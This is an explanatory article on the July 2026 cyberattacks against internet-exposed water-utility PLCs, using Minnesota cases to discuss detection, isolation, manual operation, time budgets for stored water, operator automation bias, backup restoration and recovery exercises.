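CISA said it had seen malicious activity in July against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). Some headlines referred to utilities instead of systems, such as SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. One utility can have many exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be lower.

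The attackers connected to the PLCs over the Internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. Some utilities reported flooding, and others lost water pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed during the night.

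On 30 July CISA (2026) wrote that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency later said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Both statements can be true if the notices were short, but residents who had to boil their water might still consider the disruption significant.

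Nobody has officially attributed the attacks. Many experts suspect Iran, and one anonymous expert told McLaughlin of intelligence linking the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. But investigators in Minnesota had not determined whether the same culprit was behind every incident there, according to AP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026).

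Among the Minnesota cities, Braham, with about 1,700 residents, lost its well and treatment plant and had only the water in its tower. Plymouth, with about 80,000, kept its water supply but lost contact with two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage high enough to flow onwards by gravity. WNOV (2026) reported that the public knew the names of only four of the roughly 30 affected systems, so these recoveries may not be typical.

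### Noticing

Braham's operator noticed on Monday morning that the tower needed water but the well wasn't running. "There was power — but there was no controls," the mayor said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The city first told residents that the plant was "offline for an unknown reason", according to StateScoop. Staff concluded it was an attack after learning that at least four other communities had the same problem. Calling a neighbouring waterworks is a quick way to check for an attack, because unrelated plants seldom fail in the same way on the same morning.

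In Plymouth the lift stations went offline at about 12:30 a.m., and the towers stopped sending pressure readings (CCX Media, *One Week Later*, 2026). Crews quickly realised this was unusual.

These attackers were easy to notice because a PLC disappears from the network when its address changes. A plant needs an alarm that goes off when readings stop arriving and that can wake somebody. The alarm fails if attackers keep the readings flowing but falsify them. The FBI and its partners described this tactic in the advisory they updated days before these attacks. Staff then have to notice that the readings don't match a gauge that doesn't depend on the PLC.

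### Cutting the system off

Plymouth disconnected its equipment from the cellular network and ran everything by hand. To do that in the middle of the night, a utility needs a list of every outside connection and someone with the authority to cut them. The list is often incomplete. CISA warned that operators, vendors and installers had fitted modems that might not appear in the utility's records, even at organisations with mature security.

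Isolation stops new commands but doesn't remove what the attacker has already loaded. At least one victim found altered control logic at several sites, according to the FBI and EPA. If the water works disconnects its modem while the PLC holds a program that ignores the 90 percent stop mark, the pump will still run past that mark.

Isolation alone can also stop the plant if the control network depends on something outside it. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), written with CISA, the FBI and other partners, lists common dependencies, such as shared storage, backup services, login directories and time signals. The water works could easily have one. Its PLC stops the pump when the latest level message is more than 10 minutes old, and it can measure a message's age correctly only if the clocks at the tower and the well agree. If both clocks get the time from the office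 network, they can drift apart once that network is cut off, and after some weeks the PLC may reject fresh messages as too old and stop the pump.

The guidance is part of CI Fortify, an initiative CISA launched in May 2026 to help infrastructure operators keep working during a crisis (WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026)). CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, Internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). None of this is binding regulation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

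The guidance recommends isolating in stages, because each cut also costs the operator something. Its example is a fictitious electricity transmission company that would:

1. stop remote workers from reaching the control system;
2. stop remote access from inside the company's own buildings;
3. cut all connections between the control networks and other networks;
4. cut the less important connections to other control networks;
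5. isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan. It tests isolating all its vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss a dependency. After cutting the connections, staff keep checking that nobody has restored one by accident.

CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution but accepts that operators with widely scattered sites may not be able to achieve it. The water works, for example, can't run its pump automatically without the radio link to its tower. For such links, CISA recommends treating the telephone or network company's service as hostile and encrypting the traffic with a separate device rather than the PLC's built-in encryption. Long isolation also creates risks, because the equipment misses software updates and staff carry files in on USB sticks that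 may be infected.

### Running by hand

The best-known recovery by hand followed an attack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened breakers, which cut off about 225,000 customers, according to a US Department of Homeland Security alert published two months later. They also overwrote the software in devices that connected substations to the control centres, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. In *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*, Zetter (2016) reports that customers had power again within one to six hours, but that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

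Manual operation worked well there partly because a closed breaker stays closed without anyone watching it. Crews have to keep returning to a sewer lift station because its tank refills. If a tank takes two hours to fill, and a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to a station and 20 to pump it down, one crew can look after three stations. A city with 14 stations would then need five crews for as long as the outage lasts. These figures are invented, and many stations have a local float that runs the pump without any network, but manual operation can still be harder for a large city than a small one because it has more stations to visit.

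Staffing also limits how long manual operation can last. A water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, ran by hand for about 16 hours after ransomware hit a server in March 2026, according to DysruptionHub (2026). Two or three shifts can cover that. Keeping a single post staffed around the clock for weeks takes at least four people, since a week has 168 hours, and Braham's public works department has only two.

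Manual operation needs handles, switches and valves that work without the PLC, and instructions that someone can follow at night. At the water works, the technician needs a switch that starts the pump directly and a card that gives the right chlorine setting. When the pump delivers 35 litres a second, the usual dose of one gram per cubic metre takes about one litre of solution an hour. The float switch should stay in the circuit so the tower can't overflow if the technician falls asleep.

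Some equipment has no manual mode at all:

- A protective relay has to react to a fault faster than any person could.
- The inverter that connects solar panels to the grid switches its transistors thousands of times a second.
- Many drones stay upright only because a computer corrects their motors continuously.

A person can switch such equipment off or replace it, but can't take over its job. Other processes have lost their manual mode because the owner bought motorised valves without handwheels or let the staff who knew the old procedure retire. Zetter reports that many American grid control systems lack the manual controls that helped the Ukrainians. Where people can't run the process by hand, the owner needs a spare controller on the shelf with a tested program, or a state in which the process can safely stop.

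### Hours of water against hours of work

A town keeps its water if someone can start the pump before the tower is empty:

- time to notice + time to travel + time to start the pump < usable water ÷ rate of use

Suppose an attacker locks the PLC at the water works at 10 p.m., just as the tower falls to 40 percent and the pump should start. The tower still has 200 cubic metres in it. The town draws 5 litres a second overnight, which uses 144 cubic metres by 6 a.m. It then draws 15 litres a second, which uses the remaining 56 cubic metres in 62 minutes and empties the tower at about 7:02 a.m.

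| | Alarm wakes the technician | Technician finds out at work | Same, but the pump normally starts at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 10:15 p.m. | 7:30 a.m. | 7:30 a.m. |
| Reaches the well | 10:45 p.m. | 8:00 a.m. | 8:00 a.m. |
| Pump runs by hand | 11:15 p.m. | 8:30 a.m. | 8:30 a.m. |
| Tower would be empty | 7:02 a.m. | 7:02 a.m. | 8:53 a.m. |
| Result | Nearly 8 hours to spare | No water for an hour and a half | 23 minutes to spare |

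The alarm makes by far the largest difference. Raising the start mark costs nothing to install and saves the town in this case, but the pump then starts about 1.7 times as often, which wears it out faster.

The table leaves out restoring the PLC because, once the pump runs by hand, the repair can take days without anyone losing water. If the pump had no manual switch, the owner would have to add the whole repair time to the budget, including the wait for a contractor.

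Braham's water tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). But an owner shouldn't plan on a full tower, since the operator in Braham noticed the attack because the tower needed refilling. If a full tower lasts two days and the well normally starts refilling it at 40 percent, about 19 hours of water were left. That was plenty for a 90-minute repair, but nobody knew how long the repair would take when the city wrote its first notice, which warned that the tower held only a "limited quantity" and asked residents to save water.

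Stored water also has to reach the taps. In the suburbs of Minneapolis, a computer fault once stopped three cities' water systems from communicating, and two water towers shut off automatically as a precaution. A third was out of service for maintenance, and all three cities had to tell residents to boil their water (The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*). No attacker was involved, but someone who can close a tower's valve could produce the same result.

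For sewage, the budget is measured in empty space instead of stored water. Plymouth's director of public works said that if the lift stations had stopped for long enough, wastewater could have reached people's basements.

### Why people are an unreliable backup

The table assumes that the technician knows what to do at the well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this becomes less likely as automation improves. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely run the process by hand lose their skill, yet they have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. They also need time to understand what is going on. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to work 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process,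 which an emergency doesn't allow.

Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience. At a waterworks that went automatic 25 years ago, the last person who ran it by hand may be close to retirement.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even those who seldom practised could still control the aircraft by hand quite well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A technician may likewise still know how to turn a valve but have trouble working out which one to turn.

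People also tend to trust a computer over their own instruments, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings. Half had a computer aid that announced these readings and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce a reading, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

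Newer evidence suggests that experience doesn't remove the problem, even if students in a laboratory might care less than professionals do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group correctly rated about 80 percent of the scans when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group correctly rated 82 and 46 percent.

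The radiologists weren't running a plant, and real operators may learn an aid's weaknesses. But the danger is greatest when an attack leaves the screen looking normal. One simple precaution is to have the technician read the gauge at the tower and write down the number before looking at the display. This requires a trip, so a small waterworks might do it weekly, and immediately whenever something seems odd.

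### Restoring from trusted copies

Braham's staff cut off the affected system, loaded a backup and had the plant running again in about an hour and a half, according to a statement by the mayor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In McLaughlin's slightly different account, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. They may have both loaded the backup and run the pump by hand.

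The backup of a PLC's program has to exist before the attack. CISA advises owners to keep a known clean copy in case an attacker locks them out with a new password. On many PLCs, the only way past an unknown password is to clear the memory, which deletes the program. To reload it, the owner also needs the right cable, a clean laptop with the manufacturer's software, and someone who has loaded a program before.

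Many small plants leave all this to the company that installed the system. The FBI and EPA noticed that several of the July victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, so that company's other customers may have needed it at the same time. If one installer looks after ten towns and each repair takes three hours including the drive, the last town waits 27 hours for its turn. The Australian guidance warns of this competition for vendors, installers and incident responders, and recommends agreeing on priority in advance. Keeping a copy of the program in the town's own safe costs less than such an agreement.

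The backup may contain the attacker's changes, so someone has to check it before loading it. Restoring can also destroy evidence. The altered program in the PLC may be the only record of what the attacker changed, and loading a clean copy overwrites it. Resetting a modem can erase the log that shows where the attacker came from. At the Polish heating plant, staff quickly restored the PLCs from backups, but investigators then needed months to find out how the attackers had got in.

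If the pump can run by hand, there is usually time to preserve the evidence first:

- Photograph the screens and the positions of the switches.
- Save the modem and firewall logs to a clean drive.
- Copy the program out of the PLC before replacing it, if the password still works.
- Disconnect an infected computer's network cable but leave its power on, because switching it off erases its working memory.

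Better still, the technician can install a spare PLC and keep the old one for investigators. When people are about to lose their water and the pump has no manual switch, restoring service comes before preserving evidence. The owner should set this priority in advance, since a technician alone at 3 a.m. will naturally do whatever gets the water running.

### Reconnecting

A restored PLC on the same modem, with the same open connection, is as easy to attack as before. Before reconnecting, staff should close the route the attacker used, set new passwords and turn the key switch to run once they have checked the program. The FBI and EPA also recommend examining every connected device, including modems, operator displays and workstations, and rebuilding any that the attackers seem to have reached. Staff are most likely to get this step wrong through impatience, because the plant appears to be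 working and they are tired of driving around.

Plymouth restored its connections on Tuesday afternoon, less than two days after losing them, and watched the system overnight, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). A week later, its crews were still checking sites by hand.

Braham had not reconnected by then. Its two employees were running the plant in person, and nobody could change the treatment from outside the building (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026)). The mayor said another employee or new security technology would strain the budget. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association said he had kept remote technology out of his system because updating and securing it would cost too much.

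For a town with one well, staying disconnected is a reasonable choice, but it removes the alarm that made the largest difference in the time budget. A compromise is a separate device that measures the tower's level with its own sensor and can phone the technician, but has no connection to the pump. An attacker who takes over that device can silence the alarm or cause a false one, but can't use it to stop the pump.

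### Practising a recovery

Restarting a whole power grid is much harder than restarting a pump, because most power stations need electricity from outside to start. Operators must first start the few generators that can start alone, then use them to start the others, one section of the grid at a time. In November 2018 DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried this under attack on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. The test was part of RADICS, a programme that aimed to make it possible to restart a grid within seven days of a cyberattack.

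The scenario was a blackout that had already lasted for weeks, long enough to drain substation batteries. Grid operators and security researchers used real substation equipment to try to get power to a critical site while another team attacked their systems. They couldn't trust what the equipment reported, so they also tested independent sensors and a separate emergency communications network. Attacks undid some of their progress, so they had to restore power again.

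An exercise like this is useful for finding which tools and assumptions fail. It is weaker evidence that a country could restart its grid in a week, because the test grid was small and everyone on the island knew an attack was coming.

A waterworks can run its own exercise in a morning. One person disconnects the modem and removes the technician's access to the PLC while the tower is nearly full, in case something goes wrong. The technician has to start the pump by hand, set the chlorine and load the backup program onto a spare PLC, using only the paper instructions. Someone else times each step, and these times replace the guesses in the time budget. The owner should repeat the exercise when the most experienced technician is on holiday.
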